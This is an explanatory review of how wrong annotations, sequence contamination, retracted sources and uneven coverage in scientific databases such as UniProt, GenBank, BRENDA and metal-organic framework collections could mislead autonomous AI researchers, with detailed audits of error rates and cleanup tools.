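# Errors and biases in scientific databases as a hazard for autonomous AI researchers

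## How scientific databases are built and how AI researchers use them

Scientific databases are shared collections of records about genes, proteins, chemicals, materials and diseases. Researchers look things up in them, compare new measurements with them and train software on them. In a curated database, people or software select, label and maintain the records. Many of the labels are annotations, which are statements about what the thing is or does, such as that a protein breaks down a sugar or that a mutation causes deafness. Some annotations are wrong, others rest on findings that journals have since withdrawn, and every large collection covers some parts of nature far better than others.

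Human scientists have faced these faults for decades, but AI agents now use the databases too. An AI agent is a language model that takes steps on its own, such as searching, running code and querying databases. An AI scientist is an AI agent, or a team of them, that carries out several stages of research with little human direction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that also revise hypotheses or theories in light of experiments. It calls software that plans and runs multi-step computational work an "agentic scientific system". Both kinds of system get much of their information from the same records.

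Five databases recur in discussions of the problem:

- UniProt holds protein sequences and what biologists know or infer about their functions.
- GenBank is the American archive of DNA sequences. It shares its contents with European and Japanese partners, and the joint collection held 4.56 billion sequences in June 2024, according to *DDBJ update in 2024*.
- ChEMBL lists the measured effects of drug-like compounds on biological targets, mostly from published papers.
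- The Materials Project lists properties of inorganic materials, most of them computed from quantum mechanics.
- ClinVar collects the judgements of laboratories and clinics on whether human genetic variants cause disease.

GenBank is mainly an archive, and UniProt is mainly a digest of current knowledge. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) point out that archives check for errors only when a record arrives, whereas digests need constant upkeep. Many collections fall between the two.

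### One protein, seven papers, eleven thousand records

MiaB is a bacterial enzyme that attaches a sulphur-containing group to one building block of transfer RNA, the small molecules that bring amino acids to the cell's protein-building machinery. To establish a function like this, biochemists can delete the enzyme's gene and see whether the modified building block disappears from the cell, or purify the enzyme and test it in a tube. When they publish the result, the claim is about one protein from one species.

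Next, an expert curator reads the paper. *PomBase in 2026*, an account of a database for fission yeast, describes this as translating published results into annotations on specific genes, each with its source. The curator writes a summary and picks terms from standard vocabularies, chiefly the Gene Ontology, a list of about 40,000 terms for what gene products do and where. UniProt puts the result in Swiss-Prot, its reviewed section. The work is slow. According to the overview article *UniProt* (2014), UniProt's curators worked through about 8,400 papers and created 3,300 entries in 2013, and they chose a representative subset of the literature instead of trying to cover all of it. The Swiss-Prot release of 4 November 2026 contains 576,073 entries drawn from 314,855 references, according to UniProt (2026).

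Genome sequencing finds new proteins much faster than that. Those that experts haven't reviewed go into UniProt's TrEMBL section, which held 202.6 million entries in January 2026, according to DDBJ's *UniProt Release 2026_01* (2026). That was about 350 for every reviewed entry. Nobody will ever test most of these proteins, so UniProt relies on annotation transfer, which gives a record the annotation of a similar record without a new experiment.

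*UniRule* (MacDougall, Volynkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A curator starts from a signature, a statistical description of the sequence pattern shared by a protein family, and adds conditions such as a group of organisms, a range of lengths, or certain amino acids at certain positions. If the reviewed proteins that meet all the conditions have consistent annotations, the conditions and annotations become a rule. At every release, software copies each rule's annotations to the unreviewed records that meet its conditions. In early 2020, 6,496 rules supplied annotations for 53 million proteins, 30% of the database.

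The rule for MiaB dates from 2009. HAMAP (2009), the collection it belongs to, lists four template proteins for it, from *E. coli*, *Salmonella*, *Bacillus subtilis* and the heat-loving *Thermotoga maritima*. The rule applies to all bacteria and gives each matching record a protein name, enzyme number, gene name and statement of function. *UniProt* reports that by 2014 the rule had been used to add information from seven papers on four proteins to more than 11,000 records.

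One record with the inherited name is UniProt's *A0A1G1D2T8 · A0A1G1D2T8_9BACT*. Its name field has the specific "tRNA-2-methylthio-N(6)-dimethylallyladenosine synthase", but its Gene Ontology field has only the broad term "methylthiotransferase activity". The *Thermotoga* template, UniProt's *Q9WZC1 · MIAB_THEMA*, has a more specific term in that field. A program that reads the first record's name field would therefore pick up a more specific claim than one that reads its Gene Ontology field. Databases also copy records from one another. CNGB's *tRNA-2-methylthio-N(6)-dimethylallyladenosine synthase*, a page in a Chinese gene database, reproduces the December 2022 version of another unreviewed MiaB record.

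Nothing suggests that the MiaB rule is bad. UniProt's 2014 article describes a check at every release that keeps only rules whose predictions perfectly match the curated entries in Swiss-Prot. The check would therefore miss a mistake in those entries.

### Evidence codes, identifiers and releases

The traceable history of a record, from first observation to present form, is its provenance. Part of it sits in evidence codes, tags that say what supports an annotation. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* defines more than twenty, of which four give the range:

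| Code | Support for the annotation |
|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test of this gene product |
| IBA | Reviewed inference from an evolutionary tree, traceable to experiments on related genes |
| ISS | Similarity of sequence or structure, with varying input from a curator |
| IEA | Automatic assignment that no curator reviews individually, and that users generally cannot trace to an experiment |

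UniProt labels annotations made by its rules with a distinct code, ECO:0000256, and the rule's identifier, so a reader can trace an inherited MiaB annotation to the rule, then to its four templates, and then to the papers.

A Gene Ontology (GO) evidence code describes the kind of support behind an annotation. The *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* (wiki edition) states that the codes cannot be used to measure an annotation's quality. A careless assay gets the same code as a careful one. Users also cannot simply keep the experimental annotations and drop the rest. Pop and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number had experimental evidence for that number. *How far can you borrow?*, a study of annotation transfer between species, found enough experimental annotation to work with in only 30 of 111 reference species. Even in those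 30, using only experimental annotations cut the average agreement between borrowed and true results from 0.68 to 0.42.

Anyone who wants to repeat an analysis needs the database's release number as well as each record's accession number, because records change and are sometimes removed. An accession number, such as P0AEI1 for the *E. coli* MiaB protein, is meant to stay with a record while its content changes. The November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot added 332 entries and revised the annotations of 506,048, a figure that includes trivial edits as well as changes of function. UniProt (2025) announced that it would limit its main database largely to reviewed entries and "reference proteomes", protein sets that represent a species. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 125.9 million entries that had last appeared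 there in 2025, and another 58.8 million due for removal. Removed sequences are kept in an archive called UniParc, but standard searches no longer return them.

### Three hazards

The simplest hazard is a wrong entry. UniProt lists the *E. coli* protein YcaO as helping to chemically modify S12, a ribosomal protein. *Backbone Thioamidation of a Ribosomal Subunit Protein in Pseudomonadota* reviews the evidence for that label. An earlier team had used S12 as bait and found YcaO among the proteins that bound to it, and in cells without YcaO the share of modified S12 fell from 99% to 84%. But a different enzyme, RimO, can modify a fragment of S12 without help, and cells without RimO show no modification of S12 at all. The paper's new experiments show that YcaO modifies another ribosomal protein, uL16. YcaO may still slightly affect S12, but a reader who took the UniProt label as its main function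 would be mistaken.

Entries can be wrong in other ways too. Sequence contamination occurs when DNA from one organism is recorded under the name of another. Synthetic-data contamination occurs when AI-generated records, often unlabeled, are mixed into data that users take to be real. Pop and colleagues note that the American portal of the Protein Data Bank offers five times as many structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as structures determined by experiment. Those predictions are labeled, but Pop and colleagues knew of no software in early 2025 that could detect when a submitter had left the label out. They also cite estimates that as many as 80% of annotations are wrong in some enzyme superfamilies.

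An entry can also reproduce its source accurately and still mislead if the source has been retracted, meaning that the journal has formally withdrawn it for fraud or honest error. If a journal retracted one of the seven MiaB papers, the notice would appear on the paper, three links away from the thousands of records that inherited its content. To find every affected record, a database would need to record which observations went into each inference. Pop and colleagues call for provenance this detailed, and say they know of no practical attempt to track which studies used which version of a dataset.

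The remaining hazard is uneven coverage, which can exist even when every entry is correct. Curation bias occurs when some genes, people, compounds or outcomes are systematically more likely to be recorded than others. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that one large set of reviewed annotations covers on average 78% of the protein-coding genes in vertebrates but 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. A search for a function will therefore find more of it in vertebrates, whether or not it is more common there. Inspecting individual records will not reveal this bias, and an empty field may mean either that a protein lacks the function or that nobody has looked for it.

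### Where an AI scientist meets the records

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI scientist how *E. coli* modifies protein S12. The system can run into the YcaO label at four points.

An AI researcher may have learned a protein's function label during training. Swiss-Prot is standard training material for programs that predict protein function, and a model's parameters don't record where a claim came from, so the model may later repeat the label without its evidence code. Databases can also be used to reward a model during training. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a biology model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative whose developers used the Gene Ontology as a source of reward. The model scored higher when its answers agreed with the ontology, so any gap or mistake in the ontology could affect what the model was rewarded for.

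The second point is retrieval, which means fetching records or papers for a model to use when it answers. A literature search may return the original bait experiment, the later correction, or both, depending on the index and the query.

An agent can also request the YcaO entry directly through UniProt's programming interface, which *The UniProt website API* (2025) describes. If the agent's code requests only the name field, the agent gets the helper label without the evidence behind it.

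Finally, the system may add its own results to the databases. Having accepted the label, it could give similar proteins in a newly sequenced bacterium the same label and deposit the annotated genome, where the next agent will find the label.

Some databases already add AI output to their records routinely. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that ProtNLM, a language model from Google, had supplied names for more than 28 million proteins previously marked "uncharacterized". The Gene Ontology has deployed an agent that helps research and create terms. *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation* describes other agents that review gene annotations and build a knowledge base of disease mechanisms. Models trained on such databases will learn partly from earlier models' output, a loop that machine-learning researchers study as model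 collapse.

### How the hazard differs for machines

Pop and colleagues concede that database errors seem to have done limited damage so far. They suggest that errors may cancel out, that the volume of good data may outweigh them, or that careful analysis and follow-up experiments catch them. An AI scientist that works only on a computer can't run laboratory experiments, so it can carry a wrong annotation into a finished manuscript without that check. It can do this within hours and across thousands of proteins. Many copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake, which makes errors less likely to cancel out.

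Human specialists also know things that databases don't record, such as which laboratory's assays rarely replicate or which enzyme family has a history of bad labels. King lists "tacit experimental understanding" among the strengths that people retain over machines, and the automation of error among the risks of AI scientists. King also argues that science suits AI because nature, unlike a business rival, does not set out to deceive. This is true of experiments but less true of databases, which people and programs compile partly from papers, some of which may be fabricated.

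Agents still have advantages as checkers. Few biologists will trace 11,000 annotations back to seven papers, but software can follow every link, look up every paper's retraction status and compare one release with the next. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* notes that each piece of information in a UniProt record leads back to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm, and a program can use that trail. An agent can also run its output through curators' validation software, which applies fixed logical rules. AI also helped correct the account of YcaO, since the researchers first spotted its partnership with uL16 by screening the bacterium's proteins with AlphaFold 3.

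Agents may not make these checks unprompted. Pop and colleagues observe that many human users ignore provenance, especially in large computational analyses, and an agent writing the same kind of analysis script may well do the same. Logical checks also miss some errors. Aleksander and colleagues report that when curators tested language models on writing definitions for ontology terms, some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. Those tests predate the current reasoning models, and the Gene Ontology was still evaluating its newer agent in late 2025.

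### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried to measure the danger in several ways. Audits compare a sample of records with experiments or original papers to estimate an error rate, but the rate alone does not show how often an error leads to a wrong conclusion. Mathematical models of repeated copying identify the conditions under which an error spreads, though the results depend on the accuracy of the rates used as inputs. In experiments, researchers train models on machine-generated data or give an agent a record they know to be false. This isolates cause and effect, but usually in a setting much simpler than a working laboratory. Tests of AI tools on retracted papers show how particular products behave, although the results quickly become outdated. Disputed discoveries come closest to field observation. They can show that bad source data misled a real project and how other scientists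 found out, but a few conspicuous cases are not enough to estimate how common the failure is.

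## Error counts in protein and genome databases

Biologists first counted wrong annotations by comparing the work of different research groups. Three groups had separately annotated the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very few genes, and wherever they contradicted each other, at least one had to be wrong. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) cites two early studies of this kind. One estimated that at least 8% of the assigned functions were wrong, and the other, by Devos and Valencia, estimated up to 37%, depending on how function was defined. *ENZYMAP* (de Azevedo Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the same research with ranges of 7% to 15% and 4% to 40% for *M. genitalium*, and points out that such comparisons set only a lower limit on the error rate.

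The method misses any mistake that all the groups share, and some mistakes are nearly universal. For example, almost every database listed one group of enzymes as releasing ammonia, when they release urea (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026, *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*).

### Thirty-seven enzyme families

Schnoes and colleagues instead checked database annotations against enzyme families whose reactions biochemists had worked out in detail. They chose 37 such families and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to them. The families belong to six superfamilies, which are groups of related proteins that share part of their chemistry but carry out different reactions.

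Each sequence went through four checks. It had to match the known sequence pattern of its superfamily, and then that of its family. It also had to contain the amino acids required for the reaction, and score above the family's threshold when compared with a statistical profile of confirmed members. A sequence that failed any check counted as misannotated.

Swiss-Prot, which experts review, had error rates close to 0% for most families. Rates were much higher in TrEMBL, GenBank's NR protein collection, and the metabolic pathway database KEGG, which all rely mainly on automatic annotation. Average error rates for superfamilies in these three databases ranged from a few percent for terpene cyclases to more than 60% for haloacid dehalogenases. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the sequences were misannotated in at least one database.

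Published experiments contradicted only six of 1,155 verdicts of misannotation, and the method had correctly classified 26 of 27 more proteins that laboratories later characterized. Wrong labels were rarely corrected. When the team rechecked a random 111 of the misannotated NR entries, only three had gained a correct function label. Among new NR submissions in these families, the share with errors rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005.

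Swiss-Prot did less well on a few families. De Azevedo Silveira and colleagues note that about 70% of its adenosine deaminase entries failed, and they describe a Nipah virus protein that Swiss-Prot listed as an enzyme until 2008 because it closely resembles real enzymes. UniProt's transfer rules can spread such mistakes. Some of Swiss-Prot's lead may come from its choice of proteins, which favors those that biologists have studied most.

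### Overannotation

Overannotation, which means assigning a more specific function than the evidence supports, accounted for 85% of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found in NR. For example, one protein labeled "mandelate racemase" clearly belonged to the enolase superfamily but did not match the profile of mandelate racemases. It matched another family, the fuconate dehydratases, and had the amino acids needed for their reaction. Eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong name, probably because software had copied it from one to the next.

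*A Manual Curation Strategy to Improve Genome Annotation* (Pfeiffer and Oesterhelt, 2015) traces another case to its origin. A protein from the salt-loving microbe *Halomicrobium mukohataei* had the name of an enzyme that helps make vitamin B12. The microbe lacks that pathway, including at least ten other enzymes it would need. The name came from InterPro, a database of domains, the building blocks that recur across many proteins. InterPro had named one domain after a B12 enzyme that contains it, and annotation software gave the domain's name to whole proteins, including six in this microbe. InterPro renamed the domain after Pfeiffer and Oesterhelt reported the problem, but the proteins kept the old name, and software continued to copy it to newly sequenced genomes.

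Repetition makes such errors look reliable. In *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues (2015) warn of "proof by repetition", the assumption that the most common annotation is the correct one. An AI agent that settles a conflict by counting matching records would make this assumption.

As a remedy, Schnoes and colleagues propose labeling a protein only as precisely as the evidence allows, for instance as a member of a superfamily. Many proteins would then lose their specific labels, including some that were correct.

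Language models can overannotate too. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a model trained to write a functional description from a protein's sequence. The model sometimes got the core function right but added a substrate, partner or mechanism that was not in the curated entry. The paper attributes this to training on rich, specific descriptions, which taught the model to make its annotations sound specific. If so, even accurate training data can produce overannotation. The model's most common serious error was to write a fluent, consistent description of a protein from another family.

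### One enzyme class in the laboratory

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) used laboratory experiments to check labels in BRENDA, a database that sorts enzymes by EC number, a code for the reaction an enzyme carries out. They studied EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes that use oxygen to oxidize small acids such as lactate. In 2017 BRENDA listed 1,058 distinct sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental or curated support, and 14 of those came from eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), although more than 90% of the class was bacterial.

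The team picked 122 sequences to represent the class, had the genes synthesized, and produced the proteins in *E. coli*. Only 65 were soluble enough to test, and the team tested each one with six different acids.

All previously characterized enzymes of this class contain the same domain. Of the 65 proteins tested, 24 had the domain, and 14 of those were active. The other 41 lacked it. Six of these reacted with a single acid, which suggests they are a different enzyme, and most of the rest were inactive or showed no consistent preference. Follow-up tests confirmed four other activities among the proteins without the domain.

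Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the class is misannotated. That figure is the share of all 1,058 sequences that lack the domain, so they extrapolated from 41 tested proteins to more than 800. The inference is reasonable because these sequences have little in common with real members of the class. Some of the inactive proteins may have misfolded, however. The 78% also excludes any errors among sequences with the domain, and 10 of the 24 tested from that group were inactive.

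Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that the mislabeling began with a few old mistakes. The discoverers of one bacterial enzyme misidentified it as an oxidase, and the label may then have spread to similar proteins. Between 2017 and 2019 the class grew from 601 to 1,659 sequences, not counting redundant or partial ones, but the number with the right domain fell by 11. The estimated error rate rose to 87%.

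Other annotation tools' predictions also differ from BRENDA's labels. HAMAP, the rule collection that includes the MiaB rule, did not assign the oxidase function to any sequence in the class. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that a newer tool did not assign the expected EC number to 86% of the 2017 sequences or 90% of the 2019 ones. A missing prediction does not prove a label wrong, but these results agree with the experiments.

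Most of the mislabeled proteins in this class had no real relationship to the enzymes whose label they shared, so the errors were not overannotation. The 2009 audit found this fault in only 3% of sequences. To see how common it might be elsewhere, Rembeza and Engqvist compared domains across all of BRENDA and found that about 18% of sequences lacked the domains found in characterized members of their class. These sequences may be mislabeled, but the 18% is not an error rate, because some of them are incomplete and some may have supporting experiments that are missing from the databases.

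### Ten bacterial genomes in 2026

In the newest audit, Caspi and colleagues compared protein labels in ten bacterial genomes from BioCyc, a collection of databases on genomes and metabolism, before and after curators had worked through the literature. The genomes contained 26,126 proteins, and the curators renamed about a quarter of them. In a review of 1,907 new names, roughly half appeared to change the stated function, while the others changed only the style. On average, 13% of the proteins in a genome received a new function, ranging from 5.3% to 22.7%. The lowest figure came from a strain of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* that another laboratory had already curated.

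The 13% includes additions as well as corrections, such as a first function listed for a "hypothetical" protein or a vague label made more precise. It also leaves out wrong labels on proteins that nobody has studied, since curators usually need a published experiment before they change a protein's listed function.

### Foreign DNA under the wrong name

Sequence contamination often starts with the sample. Sequencing machines read whatever DNA is in the sample, including any from the researcher, the reagents or an animal's gut bacteria. Software then joins the short reads into longer fragments, and the whole set goes into the database under one species name.

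Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues (2019), in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, explain how human DNA gets past the usual filter, which discards reads that match the human reference genome. The reference in use at the time lacked many copies of the most repetitive stretches. When the team compared one person's DNA with it, DNA from more than 1,500 copies of a repeat aligned to a single location, often poorly. Reads that match poorly can pass the filter, and these repeats are so abundant that enough reads remain to form short fragments. Gene-finding software wrongly labels some of these fragments as bacterial genes.

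The team found human sequence in 2,250 of about 130,000 bacterial and archaeal genomes in RefSeq, a curated genome collection. The U.S. National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs both RefSeq and GenBank. The contamination had created 3,437 false protein entries in NR and TrEMBL. Because the same human repeats had entered many genomes, almost identical "proteins" appeared in distantly related bacteria. Biologists usually take such similarity as a sign that evolution has preserved something important. Human DNA in bacterial genomes is also part of the dispute over a paper on microbes in tumors.

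Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, searched for foreign DNA of every kind. Their program, Conterminator, looks for stretches of at least 100 DNA letters that are at least 90% identical in organisms from different kingdoms, such as a bacterium and an animal. If one copy is on a short fragment and the other is on a long one, it flags the short fragment. It flagged 2,161,746 sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). The paper's abstract swaps the two counts, so an AI agent that read only the abstract would conclude that RefSeq is more contaminated.

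Contamination affected even the best-studied genomes. An alternative version of part of human chromosome 10 ended in about 18,000 letters of bacterial DNA, and the reference genome of the worm *C. elegans* contained about 4,000 letters from *E. coli*. In another case, 185 nearly identical proteins labeled as bacterial matched sheep DNA.

Foreign-looking DNA can be genuine, however. Breitwieser and colleagues confirmed that some gonorrhea bacteria carry a piece of human DNA. But in 2015, the first tardigrade genome seemed to show that these microscopic animals had acquired a sixth of their genes from other organisms, mainly bacteria. *Discovery of a bacteriophage sequence in a mite genome assembly* recounts that other teams soon showed the bacterial genes were contamination.

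### NCBI's screen and the cleanup

*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster screening tool that NCBI has since built. FCS-GX cuts a genome into pieces and compares them with a reference set from 47,754 species and other taxonomic groups. Its first search skips every third DNA letter, which often varies without changing the protein, and treats letters that commonly mutate into each other as the same. This lets it detect distant relatives as well as close matches. FCS-GX then assigns each sequence to a broad group, such as primates, and flags the sequence if that group conflicts with the species on the label.

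In tests, the tool rarely flagged correct DNA, with a specificity above 99.98%. It caught a smaller share of contaminants from species outside its reference set. For 1,000-letter fragments of eukaryotic DNA, the median share fell to between 17% and 63%, depending on the group of organisms. Its totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

In April 2023 NCBI ran the tool on almost 1.6 million GenBank genomes. It flagged 36.8 billion letters as contamination, or 0.16% of the total, along with 2.9 million annotated proteins. Half of the contaminated letters came from just 161 genomes. One source was cornstarch, used as an absorbent when shipping samples, which left maize DNA in a set of genomes. The contaminated share had stayed steady since 2017, despite better sequencing technology.

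RefSeq was easier to clean than GenBank because NCBI controls what goes into RefSeq. NCBI cleaned 124 eukaryotic genomes there, removing 30,356 false proteins, and used the tool to find and drop 1,284 bacterial and archaeal genomes. About 0.01% of RefSeq's letters were still suspect afterwards. In GenBank, where NCBI needs a submitter's permission to change a sequence, it cleaned 100 genomes and marked another 409 as contaminated.

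NCBI began phasing in its contamination screening tool for new submissions in May 2023. According to Galaxy Project's *NCBI Foreign Contamination Screen Tool* (2024), researchers should expect it to be used on all submissions of prokaryotic and eukaryotic genomes. This should reduce new contamination, but it leaves most of the existing contamination in GenBank.

*ParaRef* (Niemann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the remaining contamination affects research. The team screened 831 published parasite genomes with both FCS-GX and Conterminator, and at least one tool flagged contamination in 818. One supposed genome of a deer parasite consisted entirely of bacterial DNA. The team then simulated DNA from ancient feces and searched it for parasites. Contamination caused about 38,000 false matches per sample with the original genomes, compared with about 200 with cleaned genomes. In real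 ancient samples, 255 of 322 apparent parasite detections failed a test of whether the matches were spread evenly across the parasite's genome, as they should be if the parasite was present.

### Why the rates differ so much

The main audits measured different things:

| Audit | What it counted | Standard of truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnoes and colleagues | Sequences in 37 enzyme families, 2005 | Profiles based on characterized enzymes | Near 0% for most families in Swiss-Prot; superfamily averages of about 5–63% elsewhere |
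| Rembeza and Engqvist | Sequences in one BRENDA class, 2017 | Laboratory tests, extended by protein domains | At least 78% wrong |
| Caspi and colleagues | Proteins in ten bacterial genomes | Curators' reading of the literature | 13% given a new function |
| Steinegger and Salzberg | GenBank entries | Close match to another kingdom | 0.54% contaminated |
| Astashyn and colleagues | DNA letters in GenBank genomes, 2023 | Match to a reference set | 0.16% contaminated |

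The two highest figures come from difficult or suspect groups. Schnoes and colleagues say that the superfamilies they studied are probably harder to annotate than most proteins, because close relatives carry out different reactions. Rembeza and Engqvist chose a class that was easy to test, but they already had reason to suspect errors. *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High‐Throughput Activity Screen* reports an earlier screen of 12 related classes, in which 46 of 56 purified enzymes showed no activity, even with their predicted substrates.

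Error counts also depend on how an audit defines an error. One audit counts a label as wrong if it is too specific, while another also counts missing functions that curators later supplied. Experts don't always agree on the right label. Li, Whan and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual framework for human–AI collaborative genome annotation*, cite a study in which trained curators often chose different Gene Ontology terms. Audits of function also miss other faults, such as records that fuse two neighboring genes into one. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* found signs of such fusions among uncharacterized proteins in UniRef50, a set of protein clusters built by UniProt.

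Contamination counts depend heavily on the tool and the unit of measurement. FCS-GX flagged 0.16% of GenBank's bases but 1.3% of its sequences, because contaminated sequences tend to be short. In a set of parasite genomes, FCS-GX flagged 430 and Conterminator flagged 801, yet the two tools flagged similar amounts of DNA. *ContScout* reports that its new tool found more than 50,000 contaminating proteins in 844 eukaryotic genomes, while Conterminator found between 327 and 14,148 in the same set, depending on its reference database.

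Counts of human DNA contamination vary just as widely. In *Abundant Human DNA Contamination Identified in Non-Primate Genome Databases*, Longo, O'Neill and O'Neill (2011) found it in 492 of 2,749 datasets, or 18%. They searched for one common primate repeat and included raw reads as well as finished genomes. In *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, Kryukov and Imanishi (2016) counted only high-confidence cases in assembled genomes and found 154 in 45,735, or 0.3%. The 2019 search for human repeats in bacteria and archaea found 1.7%.

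Audits also go out of date quickly. The most cited error figures for protein function are for databases as they were in 2005, before UniProt introduced many of its current rules and most of today's sequences were added. The 2020 figure for RefSeq predates NCBI's cleanup.

None of these audits gives a single error rate for a whole database. To get one, researchers would have to draw records at random and establish the true function of each. Since few proteins have experimental evidence of their function, most of the sample would need new laboratory work. Nearly half of the proteins in the BRENDA experiment could not be put through the first test. A single rate would also be a poor guide to any particular record, because error rates differ between protein families. In the 2009 audit, the enolase superfamily had an average error rate of 24% in NR, but the rate was 0% for fuconate dehydratases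 and 90% for mandelate racemases.

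## Error counts in chemistry and materials databases

Audits of protein databases ultimately depend on experiments, because a protein's sequence does not reveal whether its functional label is right. Crystal structures are easier to check, because their atoms have to obey the rules of chemical bonding, and software can apply those rules to millions of files. Most work on checking crystal structures concerns metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous solids in which organic molecules called linkers join metal atoms into a lattice. Gases fit into the pores, so MOFs may be useful for capturing carbon dioxide or storing hydrogen. *CoRE MOF DB* (Zhao, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of MOFs and similar materials in the literature at more than 100,000. That is too many to test in a laboratory, so researchers simulate how much gas each one would take up and then try to make the best performers.

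### How errors get into a simulation file

Crystallographers usually determine the structure of a metal-organic framework (MOF) by X-ray diffraction. They work out from the scattered X-rays where the electrons are, averaged over the whole crystal and the duration of the measurement. A simulation needs a structure with one position for every atom and no net electric charge. Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, describe the errors that can arise in getting from the diffraction data to such a structure.

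Hydrogen atoms are often missing from crystal structures because they scatter X-rays weakly. Programs can add them back by rule, but Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizable classification of crystal structure error types using graph attention networks* that these programs often misplace hydrogens or leave them out near metal atoms.

Disorder is a second source of error. A ring of atoms may point one way in half of a crystal's repeating units and another way in the rest. The crystallographer correctly lists both positions, each with an occupancy of one half. If a program treats both positions as occupied at once, the atoms overlap. If it deletes both, part of the molecule disappears. Disorder also matters in the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory.

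Wrong charges usually come from cleaning, in which programs remove the solvent from a freshly made MOF's pores so that the empty material can be simulated. The programs sometimes also remove loose ions that balance the framework's charge. In a zinc MOF with the database code DUNXUH, cleaning removed the positive ions, so the zinc atoms appeared to have a charge of 3+ instead of 2+.

Small mistakes can have large effects. Zhao and colleagues found a structure to which modeling software had added the wrong number of hydrogens. The original paper did not settle where the hydrogens belonged, so the team built nine possible versions, whose predicted affinities for water differed by up to a factor of ten.

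### The oxidation-state test

*Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (White, Gibaldi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOSAEC, a program that looks for such errors by checking the oxidation state of each metal atom, which is the number of electrons it has formally given up. Missing hydrogens or ions change the oxidation state that a file implies, sometimes to a value that no real atom could have.

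One example is SEYDUW, a MOF containing yttrium. Two water molecules are attached to the metal in the real material, but the file lacks their hydrogens and shows only bare oxygen atoms. Gibaldi, Kapeliukha and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAEC-DB*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for this structure:

1. The program reads the atoms' positions, assigns the bonds, and separates the metal atoms from the ligands, the molecules or ions attached to them.
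2. It gives each nonmetal atom a formal charge by counting its bonds to other nonmetals, with a double bond counting as two. An oxygen atom in water has two bonds and a charge of zero. The bare oxygens in SEYDUW have none, so each gets a charge of 2−.
3. It adds up the charges in each ligand. The two oxygens contribute 4− in total, and the other ligands must contribute 3−, since the yttrium in the real material is 3+.
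4. Where a ligand can spread its charge over several metal atoms, the program divides the charge between them. It tries several rules for doing so, from strictly local sharing to sharing across the whole structure.
5. It assumes that the structure is neutral overall, so the yttrium has to balance a charge of 7− and gets an oxidation state of 7+.
6. It tests the result. An oxidation state should be a whole number, should not exceed the number of outer electrons the metal can give up, and should occur in more than 1% of that metal's reported structures. Yttrium has only three such electrons, so 7+ is impossible.

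MOSAEC flags a whole structure if a single metal atom fails its test. It calculates the oxidation state from the file as it stands, and uses the metal's usual states only to test the result. A machine-learning model trained on known structures might well assign yttrium its usual 3+ even if the file lacked hydrogens, and the error would go unnoticed.

White and colleagues checked MOSAEC by hand on about 16,000 structures from CoRE MOF, a widely used database of experimental MOFs, and found it 95% accurate when it flagged an error. According to Gibaldi and colleagues, it was only about 85% accurate when it cleared a structure. Most of the missed errors involved metals with several common oxidation states. For example, if a negative ion is missing from a copper MOF, the copper may appear to be 1+ when it is really 2+, and MOSAEC doesn't flag the structure because both states are common. For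 the later journal version of the study, Chung and Lah report 14,796 structures and an accuracy of 96%.

These figures imply that MOSAEC undercounts errors in a database like CoRE. If it flags 40% of the structures, about 38% of all structures are correctly flagged and another 9% are faulty but not flagged, so the true error rate is about 47%. This correction may not apply to other databases, because a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in a database with few errors.

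### Fourteen databases and eight screening studies

White and colleagues ran MOSAEC on 14 leading databases with more than 1.9 million metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) in total. In most of the databases, over 40% of the structures had errors.

Many of these MOFs are hypothetical structures that software assembled from building blocks, often taken from experimental databases. Chung and Lah report that most collections built from CoRE's building blocks had error rates above 40%. Two collections with other building blocks had rates of 40% and 21%. Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues report that about 13% of organic building blocks and 51% of inorganic ones were chemically invalid in an earlier manual check. A single bad metal cluster can make every structure that contains it invalid, so hundreds of thousands of faulty entries may come from far fewer original mistakes. The assembly programs can also introduce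 errors, for instance by forcing a tetrahedral block into a flat, square position. Chung and Lah point out that nobody has separated the effects of bad building blocks and faulty assembly in a controlled comparison.

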